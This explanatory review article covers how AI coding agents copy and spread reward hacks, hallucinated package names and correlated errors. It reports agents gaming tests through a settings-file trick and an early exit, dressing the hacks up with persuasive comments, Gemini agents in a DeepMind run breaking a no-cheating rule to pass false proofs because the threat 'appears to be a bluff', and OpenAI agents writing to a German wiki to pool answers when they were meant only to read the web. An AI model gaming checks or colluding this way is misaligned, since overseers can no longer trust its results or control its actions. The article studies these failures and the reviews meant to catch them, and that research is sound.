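The researchers passed each agent's accepted solutions to the next agent, for six steps, to test whether a trick would survive without its source. Every agent after the source used the same untrained model. Across all the problems, sound solutions generally diluted the hacks. On hard problems, which the model solved honestly at most half the time, the settings trick remained common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The early exit became more common in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, rising sharply between the second and third steps.

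Gemma had usually submitted only the early exit, but later agents in those Gemini chains put it inside normal-looking programs and added comments explaining why it was needed. Claude Opus 4.8 rated these comments and found that they became more frequent and more persuasive with each step. Other models also copied the revised version more often, as the last column of the table shows. Qwen3-235B copied it more than five times as often as the original. Nobody had asked the agents to make the trick more appealing. If agents do the same with ordinary mistakes, a bad fix could pick up better documentation each time somebody reuses it, though no experiment here tested that.

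A model that ignores a hack at first may use it after its own attempt fails, so an experiment that records only first attempts would not detect this. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack on its first attempt. When that attempt failed and it could try again with the error messages, it used a hack in 14.5% of cases after reading three examples with the settings file, and in 24.9% after reading ten.

Shared memory also spread the tricks, though less effectively. In each of 12 rounds, a source agent and an untrained agent solved the same new problem and saved their code and test results where the untrained agent could read them later. With the settings trick, hacks made up 28.7% of submissions for Claude Opus 4.7, 16.0% for Qwen3-235B and 14.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates may be lower because the memory started empty and also contained the untrained agent's own work.

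Some models that did not pick up hacks from code did so from written plans. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the settings trick from code, but when the Qwen source wrote it a plan in plain English, it used a hack on 16% of problems at the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6.4%. In Vaid's experiment, when agents passed on only notes, showing the first agent an accepted cheat made little difference to the next one. Text can evidently pass on a trick if it spells out what to do, as the Qwen source's plans usually did.

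Agents delivered far fewer hacks when they could choose an honest program that passed the tests. In one experiment, an agent saw four candidate programs and their test results, one from a source and three from untrained models, and had to produce a final version. When only the source's program had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 23% of cases with the settings trick and 43% with the early exit. When an honest program had passed too, no model delivered a hack in more than 1% of cases. Both programs had the same test result, so the agents must have judged the code itself. They might also be able to tell a safe version of `find_user` from an unsafe one, but an unsafe query is harder to spot than a command that stops the tests.

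### Reviewers that also reject good work

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review in teams where the Qwen source wrote the plans and an untrained agent wrote the code. One was self-review, in which the agent had to check whether its program solved the problem or only exploited the tests, and rewrite it if necessary. Self-review reduced hacking in every model they tested, but most models still produced some hacks.

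A verifier, a second model that accepts or rejects the finished program, blocked most hacks. Most verifiers let more hacks through when told that the program had passed all its tests. That test result, which the hack had falsified, made the code look more trustworthy. In Vaid's teams, the accepted label had a similar effect on agents deciding what to copy.

The researchers also sent rejected programs back for revision, up to four times. Every verifier reduced the number of hacks that reached the end, and several brought it to zero or close to it. Even these strict verifiers rejected some genuine solutions, as Hu and colleagues confirmed by reading the programs. These mistakes waste time and can also increase the share of hacks among the remaining programs.

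The tests of both remedies used a single planner that often recommended cheating outright. An SQL injection flaw is harder for a reviewer to spot than open cheating, because the code solves the problem and its author wasn't trying to fool anyone.

### Why the two studies rank models differently

Vaid's results suggest that Claude models resist cheats and OpenAI's models copy them. Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying the settings trick in 74% of submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. The results don't directly conflict, because the two studies tested different models for copying. Copying rates can also vary widely among one company's models. Claude Opus 5 copied the trick 16% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time.

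The instructions may account for part of the difference. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and permission to stop and report a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used that permission every time. The agents in Hu and colleagues' copying tests had neither the rule nor the permission. A model that follows written rules closely could do well with such instructions and badly without them.

The problems also differed, since no honest program could pass Vaid's tests, while Hu and colleagues' problems had real solutions. GPT-5.5 may have solved many of those and had little need for a trick, which would fit with its greater willingness to cheat after a failure. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may also copy little because it doesn't know how to use the trick. Vaid thinks this is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, since it recognised and reported the faulty test.

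Until somebody runs the same models through both set-ups, neither ranking is a good guide to which company's agents are safer to put in a group.

### A library of accepted proofs

In the two studies above, the researchers usually supplied the first cheat, but in a Google DeepMind run that Paglieri and colleagues wrote up as a case study, an agent found one by itself. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that any submission that tried to get around the checker would be rejected. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library.

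Every proof that passed the automatic checker went straight into the library. After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered that it could get a false proof past the checker by quietly changing what the problem's symbols meant. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, other agents browsing the library for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out the method and saved it in their own reference files. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

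Nine agents used the method without hesitation, and another five refused at first but then gave in. Twenty-four objected, and 62 never noticed the method because the problems ran out before they came across the false proofs. So 14 of the 38 agents that knew about the method used it. The low overall share of cheats reflects how quickly the run ended as much as the agents' honesty.

The agents that gave in had seen others cheat without any penalty. One reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". They were also racing each other, because each problem closed for everyone as soon as the checker accepted a proof, and honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. This pressure makes the run a poor model of everyday programming, where another project's quick fix doesn't stop a developer from writing a better one.

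The agents that objected relied on being able to see and message each other, which was also how the method had spread. One agent checked the library, found that the proofs were empty and wrote to three others. Another confirmed the flaw with its own test file, declined to exploit it, and posted a public warning with a bug report. Several proposed repairs to the checker. But nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints during the run, and Clark explains that the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. The system had already accepted the false proofs by the time the agents could object. In Vaid's teams, too, warnings had the least effect at that stage.

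According to The Next Web, the researchers think that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have ended the audit. One agent found the method without help, so some cheating would have occurred anyway, but without the library the others would have had to rediscover the method themselves. Agents may also find other channels, as OpenAI's agents did on a German wiki. The researchers expect agents to find new gaps in a checker faster than people can close them, so they would rather keep the library open and add rules for disputes and gradually increasing penalties. They haven't yet shown that such rules work.

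The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in other independent runs. There was no comparison group without a library, so we can't tell from the run how much the library added. The record of how the method spread is better evidence, because agents looked up the false proofs themselves and wrote down what they had learned.

### From teammates to strangers on the web

An agent that searches the web reads code by strangers, so the rates above will be too high for the reuse loop if models trust teammates more than strangers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested the effect of group membership with 12 open models, which answered questions after seeing seven participants agree on a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants belonged to no group, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when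 they belonged to another.

Most of this difference disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The rates were 6.7%, 8.1% and 5.6%, and on average the group no longer had a statistically significant effect. Coding agents normally reason as they work, so a bad page probably influences them only slightly less when it comes from a stranger.

A repeated wrong answer can sway models even when it is attributed to no one. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, showed them six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and asked again. With no speaker named, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. They abandoned 74.8% when the wrong answer appeared as text from an unknown web page and 79.4% when it came from a panel of experts.

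Differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to conflict with Vaid's, in which few agents used the snippet. The models that Hu and Qu tested had at most 9 billion parameters, had to answer immediately and couldn't check anything. They also had no reason to refuse, since repeating an honest mistake breaks no rule, whereas Vaid's agents had to break an explicit one to use the snippet.

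A model's refusal to cheat may therefore not predict much about how it handles ordinary flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, yet it was one of the five models that wrote less secure code in Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tests when the surrounding code was insecure. But an insecure function doesn't help an agent pass tests the way a hack does, so the percentages don't show whether agents would copy ordinary bugs more or less often than hacks.

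The findings on labels may carry over better to public code, which also comes with signs of approval, such as votes on an answer or a merged pull request. Like the accepted label in Vaid's teams, these signs can be attached to code with a flaw that nobody checked for. A flawed version of `find_user` can get many votes because it does find users. Researchers could change only the number of votes on a page to test whether votes make agents copy such a function more often.

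Search is the largest omission in these experiments. Vaid's agents had the record in their working folder, Hu and colleagues put the examples directly into the model's context, and the DeepMind agents browsed a library devoted to the problems they were working on. On the web, an agent must first enter a query that leads to the flawed page. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the two search programs picked the planted function for only 38% and 5% of requests. If agents found flawed examples at those rates and copied 94% of the ones they saw, they would copy a flawed example in about 36% of tasks with the first program and 5% with the second.

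## Experiments on why different agents make the same mistake

In the group experiments, agents often copied flawed solutions they could see. To measure how much this copying adds to the effect of shared training, researchers first need to know how often models agree on wrong answers when they work separately.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers that hundreds of models had given separately to multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right because two good models agree on most questions by being correct.

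HELM, a Stanford collection of test results, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. A second collection, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Those models matched 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance, and every pair exceeded the chance level.

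In the Hugging Face data, pairs of models from the same developer agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy and several other features. A shared basic design added 7.6 points. But accurate models tended to share wrong answers even when their developers and designs differed. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

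Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers deliberately include wrong options that look right, and people who don't know an answer would often pick the same one. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate agreement, because every model that gives the correct answer is marked as making the same error. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, since a better model makes fewer real mistakes and the false ones become a larger share of its total. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when researchers choose a different definition of independence or a different set of models and questions.

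Experiments that compare answers with and without a shared page avoid much of this difficulty, because tempting options and faulty answer keys affect both conditions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement on all questions, right and wrong, and corrected it for accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

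Chance agreement is how often two equally accurate models would give the same answer if they erred independently and chose evenly among the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 60% of ten-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 36% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on 1.8%, so they would agree on 37.8% in total. If they actually agree on 60%, κ is about 0.36, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie doesn't count as a full disagreement.

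The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend, since models agreed only slightly more on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that coding agents use.

Similar blind spots also weaken the checks agents make before accepting a solution. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, where the researchers had the right answers, Qwen2.5-7B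 scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. An agent reviewing another's code may also approve a flaw that it would have written itself.

### Newer models

Those results come from models released by early 2025, and newer measurements differ widely. Most report a correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. The average correlation between the errors of leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, was 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate, so a developer who mixes the two kinds gains independence partly by accepting more mistakes.

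Some leading models may make largely different mistakes. The main evidence is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which reports a correlation of 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But the comparison used only 62 tasks, so the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could be as high as about 0.36.

Models seem much more alike when they predict future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting probably overstates how similar models are at other tasks, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

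Lack of knowledge may also make models err together. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested four Claude and two Qwen models and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for events from before their training data ended and 0.62 for later ones. For the later events, the models may have fallen back on similar cautious guesses. If questions about a new software library have the same effect, agents without search will share the most errors on the questions where they need search most.

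### Similar answers to open-ended requests

A request for text or code has many more acceptable answers than a multiple-choice question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that models give similar responses even to such open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the responses formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

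To compare responses, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how closely two lists matched. A score above 0.8 counted as convergence. For a baseline, they compared responses to unrelated requests, which typically scored about 0.11.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too easy to beat, because answers to different requests don't share a topic. They looked instead at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high doesn't reliably show that two answers express the same idea. Still, the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

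When Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models a similar request, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Other answers used pickpockets, glaciers and 23 comparisons that each appeared fewer than seven times. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics tested. The researchers also found that rewording the request reliably made the answers more diverse, without any retraining.

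Similarity scores of this kind are a poor way to count shared bugs. Two correct functions for the same job should look alike, and a safe version of `find_user` differs from the unsafe one by only a few characters. So two programs could score close to 1 whether or not they shared the flaw.

### Inventing the same package name

Hallucinated package names make a better test because each name can be checked against the registry, and there are so many possible names that two models should rarely invent the same one by chance.

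Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. He checked the package names in their answers against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions were invented names. The models invented 2,282 different names in total, and 104 of them appeared in the answers of all five.

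Those 104 names are under 5% of the total, but by the study's counts they make up 2,699 of 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. The average overlap between two models was 0.219, meaning that both models invented about 22% of the names that either one invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, at 0.342. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest, at 0.176, so models from the same company don't necessarily share more inventions than models from rival companies.

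There is no exact chance level for these overlaps, because models build names from familiar words and conventions rather than random strings, which would almost never match. More than half of the 104 shared names were one character away from a real package's name. Churilov also suggests that all five models learned from similar tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name. And models may extend a convention too far. For instance, programs written with the Ember framework import `@ember/service`, but that module is part of a larger package and can't be installed separately.

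The models answered without looking anything up, so they couldn't have copied the names from each other during the test. In finished projects, though, these names would look the same as one that spread through copied files, as react-codeshift did.

Each model answered each question once, so the results don't show how often a model would invent the same name if asked again. Models did repeat invented names across different questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, used 605 invented names a total of 1,098 times. In the earlier study of 16 models that Churilov set out to repeat, 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's answers.

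### When agents review each other's code

The measurements so far are of models working alone. Ganesh and colleagues studied what changes when agents give each other feedback. In their coding test, one agent wrote a program and four others reviewed it for security, efficiency, correctness and readability. Each reviewer suggested improvements and scored the program from 1 (not ready to use) to 5 (ready). The first agent then revised its code, and the group repeated this for five rounds.

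The researchers used three measures of homogenization, all based on the reviewers' scores:

- Conformity means that the scores move closer together from one round to the next.
- Polarization means that the average score moves closer to either end of the scale.
- Inertia means that the average score changes less with each round.

Suppose the four reviewers give scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the first round, 4, 4, 4 and 5 in the second, and 4, 4, 5 and 5 in the third. The scores move closer together after the first round, which is conformity. The average rises from 3.5 to 4.25 to 4.5. Its movement toward the top of the scale is polarization, and the shrinking size of the steps is inertia.

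All three trends appeared in the coding groups and in groups that screened job applicants or reviewed scientific papers. In most settings, the variance of the scores fell by about half or more. The average score moved by up to half a point towards an extreme, and the last change was typically less than a fifth of the first.

These trends could appear even if the reviewers didn't influence each other. If the programmer fixes the problems each reviewer raised, the scores should rise and converge because the code is better, and later rounds should change less because fewer problems remain. Having new reviewers score the same revised programs without seeing the earlier rounds would help separate the effect of better code from the reviewers' influence on each other.

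In the security test, the groups completed 280 unfinished pieces of Python and C++ code designed to lead models to write vulnerable code. Ganesh and colleagues scanned the finished programs with CodeQL and found that feedback reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to 50%. But among programs with an average review score of at least 3, some types of vulnerability became more common over the rounds.

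Two of these types of flaw increased in groups running different models. One was URL redirection, in which a program sends a visitor to whatever web address is in the link, which helps criminals disguise a fake site. The other was log injection, in which visitors can add false entries to a program's records. According to the researchers, the programmer kept adding such flaws to the code while the reviewers grew overconfident. Once the reviewers had decided a program was ready, they tended to overlook flaws the programmer introduced later.

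Part of this growth may come from how the researchers selected the programs. As scores rise, more programs pass the threshold, so the number of flawed programs above it can increase even if the flawed share falls. For example, if 10% of 100 approved programs are flawed, that is 10 programs, but 8% of 200 is 16. Averaging the reviewers' scores can also hide a low score from a reviewer who noticed the problem. If the security reviewer gives a program 1 and the other three give it 4, the average is 3.25 and the program counts as ready. Letting the security reviewer block a program might therefore stop some of these flaws without making any agent better at finding them.

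The agents exchanged feedback only within their own group and did not search the web, so groups running different models couldn't have copied a vulnerability from each other. Shared training and the coding tasks are both likely reasons that the same types of vulnerability grew. Code designed to invite URL redirection, for example, makes the same mistake likely for any model. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in programmers, who fail on the same inputs when those inputs are hard for everyone.

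### New seeds and mixed models

A simple way to look for diversity is to rerun the same agents with a different random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices as it writes. Ganesh and colleagues ran each group ten times with different seeds. The programs and scores varied, but the same kinds of vulnerability kept appearing.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps to explain why different agents make the same mistake. In the study, small models repeatedly gave rough numerical estimates for the same questions. On any one question, a model's answers scattered almost independently around their average, but that average was often wrong. A new seed changes the scatter but not the average. Across all the questions in one data set, two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from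 different models. To check whether a faulty answer key could be responsible, the researchers removed the suspicious questions, but this changed the shared error by only about 5%.

Suppose a model writes an unsafe version of `find_user` 90% of the time. Changing the seed leaves that chance at 90%, and a vote among ten programs will almost always favour the unsafe version. At least one of the ten will still be safe 65% of the time, so repeated runs can help if a security test picks out a safe one.

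Having a model choose its words more randomly doesn't make its writing as varied as human writing, at least in old models. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), Llama 2 used about 19,000 different words in its reviews at the least random settings and 34,000 at the most random. The human-written reviews contained about 85,000.

Using different models is more promising, but the results conflict. Ganesh and colleagues tried all six pairings in which one of three models wrote the code and another reviewed it. They found that specific vulnerabilities still grew and saw no noticeable benefit from mixing models. All three were open-weight, so the test didn't include the combination of leading and open-weight models that had the lowest error correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

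Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, did find a benefit from mixing models. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules rather than a model judge. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between their failures, and mixing models had the same effect in two other team arrangements. Choosing a second model from another company brought no significant further improvement.

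The second agent received the first one's work, so an error at the start could have caused both failures, and the 90.0% doesn't measure the effect of shared training alone. A different model may have helped because it tended to make different mistakes, or because it was more likely to notice a fault in the work it received. Either explanation is enough for a developer who only wants fewer joint failures, but only the first would apply to agents that never see each other's work.

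Adding models gives diminishing returns if they tend to err together. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images and estimated that they were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Error correlation averaged 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families, so even models from different families shared many mistakes.

### Discussion and search can push in opposite directions

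*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compared agents that answered independently with agents that debated or passed answers down a chain. Communication often made the agents more correlated in which questions they got right and wrong. Correlations were much higher on tests of general knowledge and common misconceptions than on mathematics and reasoning problems. A higher correlation isn't necessarily bad, since agents also become more alike when a discussion corrects their errors.

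Sometimes the discussion only does harm. In *POIROT* (2026), agents tried to work out which part of a multi-agent system had caused a failure. Reading each other's assessments before voting made them more unanimous in all nine configurations. On one data set, about half of the verdicts changed from right to wrong, and none changed from wrong to right. The agents tended to blame the component with the most visible problem, which often hadn't caused the failure. Agents writing code are better protected, because they can run a program to settle a disagreement.

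A group can also keep an error after its source is removed. In their hiring test, Ganesh and colleagues instructed one evaluator to favour applicants of a certain ethnicity or gender for two rounds, then removed the instruction. The other evaluators had already picked up the bias, and it persisted in their scores in later rounds. The same influence had much less effect if it began in a later round, when the scores had become harder to change. Early review might therefore prevent more shared errors than equally careful review at the end.

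Search can make agents less alike. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that models made a significantly wider range of factual claims after retrieving documents than they did from memory. Presumably the documents contained information that the models wouldn't have mentioned unaided. But the researchers warn that this advantage could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate the sources. More varied claims also aren't necessarily more accurate, and the study didn't test code.

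### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how much a shared source adds to the effect of shared training on agents' common mistakes, researchers could give agents the same tasks under three conditions: without search, with a separate, independently written page for each agent, and with the same page for all. The pages would need to contain errors equally often in the last two conditions, so that each agent would be about as likely to fail in either one and only the overlap between failures should differ.

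Suppose two agents share a gap in their training that makes both fail on 5% of the tasks, whatever they read. The pages are wrong on 10% of the tasks, and an agent that reads a wrong page copies the error 60% of the time. If the agents make no other mistakes, the results would be:

| | No search | Separate pages | One shared page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails | 5% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Both agents fail | 5% | 5.3% | 8.4% |

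Even without search, the agents fail together on 5% of the tasks because of their shared training. Giving them a shared page instead of separate pages adds 3.1 percentage points, which is the effect of the shared source. Researchers who tested only the shared-page condition might attribute the whole 8.4% joint failure rate to the page.

Repeating the three conditions with pairs of the same model and pairs of different models would show how much using different models helps in each condition. Using different models might greatly reduce the 5% but barely affect the extra failures from the page. The researchers should also record each agent's wrong answers, since two agents can fail the same task for unrelated reasons.

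The researchers would have to assign the pages at first, because similar models searching on their own might open the same page. They could measure how often that happens in a later run with ordinary web search.

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that some common measures of joint failure can rank conditions in the wrong order when agents have different failure rates. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of the tasks and another on 40%. Even if the second fails every time the first does, both fail on only a quarter of the tasks where either fails. Two agents that each fail on 40% could score higher on this measure even if their failures were less closely related. The researchers avoided this problem by using the odds ratio, which divides the odds that one agent fails when the other fails by the odds that it fails when the other succeeds.

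No published experiment with working models seems to have combined these conditions. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) comes closest in design. It considers groups of agents that vote on whether to make a risky change to a computer system, and varies both the models and the evidence. In its analysis of a vote that needs two approvals out of three, one corrupted source is enough to mislead three different models that all read it. With three copies of one model and three separate sources, it takes two corrupted sources.

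That result follows from the assumptions. For this comparison, He and Yu count only faults in the evidence, and they acknowledge that it does not cover faults shared by every copy of the model. They tested the idea in simulations where they programmed how faults spread. They have published 120 tasks that others could use to test it with real models.

Other studies cover part of the design. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gave three models the same documents and had them answer without communicating. In one case, they had to decide whether a bill with large cuts to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, would become law. All three found the relevant figures and recognised that the cuts would probably be large enough, but they answered no because no document explicitly said that the bill had been signed.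 The documents were incomplete rather than false. The study had no condition in which each model had different documents, so we can't tell how often the models would have agreed anyway.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), an attack study, also had agents read from one shared feed. The agents accepted a false rumour more than half the time, even when a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material made the final decision. The researchers recommend recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself, so that later agents can tell repetition from independent support.

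Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tests might be the easiest to extend, because they already vary the security of the surrounding code. Researchers could add a condition in which each model gets a different insecure example, with flaws in different places. If the models then stopped failing on the same tasks, the shared example would be the likely cause. If they still failed on the same tasks, the likely cause would be shared training or the difficulty of the tasks.

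## Documented cases on the public web

Suppose an agent appears to have posted a wrong fix in a comment on a bug report, and three other projects later contain the same fix. To confirm that the error spread between agents, an auditor would need to find out whether an AI wrote the comment, whether another agent retrieved it, whether reading it changed what that agent did, and whether several agents then failed in the same way. The answer to any of these questions could be no. A person may have written the comment, the developers of the other projects may have copied the fix themselves, or their agents may have made the same mistake without seeing the comment, because of shared training.

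In an experiment, researchers can answer these questions because they choose what each agent reads. On the public web, a site's owner can usually see which addresses requested a page, but only the agent's operator can see what the agent did with it, and few operators publish records of this. Each case below therefore leaves at least one of the four questions unanswered.

### An invented package name in 237 repositories

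The command `npx` downloads and runs a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, in one step. In January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories referred to a package called react-codeshift, which didn't exist. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, found the name while searching for `npx` commands that refer to missing packages. To keep an attacker from claiming the name, he registered it on 14 January and published an empty package under it.

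The commands were in agent skills, text files that tell a coding agent how to do a particular kind of job. Eriksen traced them all to one commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills to a public collection. At least two of these skills told agents to run react-codeshift. One was for modernising code written with React, a library for building web pages, and another was for upgrading the packages a project depends on. The name looks like a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which both help programmers rewrite old code automatically. The commands also listed files inside the invented package, arranged as they would be in a real one.

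An AI almost certainly wrote the skills. Eriksen describes all 47 as generated by a language model and saw no sign that a person had reviewed them. He gives no separate proof that a model wrote them, but a person who had used the real tools would probably have known their names.

In this case, the package name spread by copying. Its presence in many repositories doesn't prove that by itself, because different models often invent the same package names, as Churilov's experiment showed. But about 100 of the repositories were forks, which are copies of a whole project made through GitHub, and they kept the skill in the same folder as the original. One user had put it into more than 30 of their own repositories. A handful of others had moved the file, and there was also a Japanese translation. In one repository, someone had replaced `npx` with `bunx`, a similar command from a different toolkit.

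Agents probably did little of this copying. A developer who forks a collection of dozens of skills may never open the one with the flaw, so the count of 237 repositories overstates how many times someone decided to trust the command. Eriksen writes of "agents teaching agents", but he doesn't identify any copy that an agent made. The translation and the switch to `bunx` are more interesting, because a person or an agent changed the text and still kept the invented name.

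We can't calculate the propagation factor R from these numbers. Eriksen found over 200 repositories in December and 237 by mid-January, but R is calculated from the shares of skills that are flawed, and the number of sound skills may have grown just as fast. There was also hardly any acceptance check, since a fork succeeds whether or not anybody has run the commands in it.

The only evidence that anyone acted on the instructions comes from npm's download counts. The package was downloaded about 74 times on the day Eriksen published it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 times on the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to security scanners and mirrors (servers that keep copies of the registry), which together usually download a new package 60 to 100 times. According to Eriksen, other packages of this kind get no downloads after that, so he concludes that the 12 later downloads came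 from agents following the skills.

The counts show only that somebody or something requested the package 12 times after the first day, when he would have expected no requests. No log identifies who made them. A person could have typed the command, since a skill reads like ordinary documentation, or all 12 requests could have come from one developer's automatic builds. The counts also can't cover the three months before 14 January, when any attempt to install the package would have failed. They may also be too low, because `npx` can reuse a package it has already downloaded.

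If agents did make those requests, the skill probably changed their behaviour, though a model that invented the name once could do so again unprompted. Before Eriksen registered the name, an agent that ran the command would have got an error and could have looked for another tool. Afterwards, the download would have worked, but the package contained nothing to run. All agents that followed the skill would have failed at the same step. That would be a mild form of correlated failure, since it is obvious and easy to fix. Nobody has published a record of even two agents failing this way. If an attacker had registered the name first, the result would have been much more serious, because the same agents would all have run the attacker's code.

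The original now seems to be correct. On 7 March, Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated security audit of that skill, listed commands for jscodeshift and another tool called codemod. Snyk had also found jscodeshift in a separately listed copy on 16 February. This suggests that somebody had replaced the invented name, but the audit may not list every command in the file, so the old name could still have been there. The audit also warned about the new commands because they download and run scripts from GitHub. Forks don't receive later changes unless their owners ask for them, so many of the other copies may still contain react-codeshift.

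### Answers on a German wiki

A case from the summer of 2026 provides much stronger evidence that agents read each other's work. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published a report at collusion.wiki on about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public websites between May and July. Most were on DSEWiki, a German programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous ten years.

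The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents timed research tasks, for which they were supposed to read the web but not write to it. A task usually had five rounds. In one example, the agent had more than 15 minutes for the first question, then a break of over 40 minutes in which it could search but didn't know what the later questions would be. It might then have only about a minute for each of them. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that found the right page could copy the answer or learn the next question early.

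The posts began on 24 May as lists of useful links. From 16 June, the agents wrote to one another directly and made about 13,000 edits within a week. They asked for answers and pooled their results. One agent stored parts of IPEDS, a large set of statistics on American colleges, in compressed form across several wiki pages.

AI agents almost certainly wrote these posts. On DSEWiki, 98.5% of the apparent agent edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI uses to train and run its models, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had written to several websites. A name such as OpenAIResearcher is not proof by itself. The number of agents is less certain. The researchers counted over 3,700 names, but the agents chose these themselves, and one agent could have used several.

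Other agents also read the posts. Within several minutes of an edit, the tool that OpenAI's models use to open web pages usually requested the same page. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from this tool in June. Some of these may have come from agents checking their own posts, so the timing alone doesn't prove that a second agent was reading. The conversations are better evidence. In one, an agent posted a technical tip, and 14 minutes later another reported using it successfully. We have only the second agent's word that the tip worked, but its message leaves little doubt that the post changed what it did.

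All this is evidence of reuse, but it does not show that errors spread. Showing that would require finding a wrong answer from the wiki in the work of an agent that had read it. The researchers could see only what the agents wrote in public. The agents' reasoning is in OpenAI's records, and their final answers presumably are too. If the shared answers were correct, the agents became more alike by being right more often.

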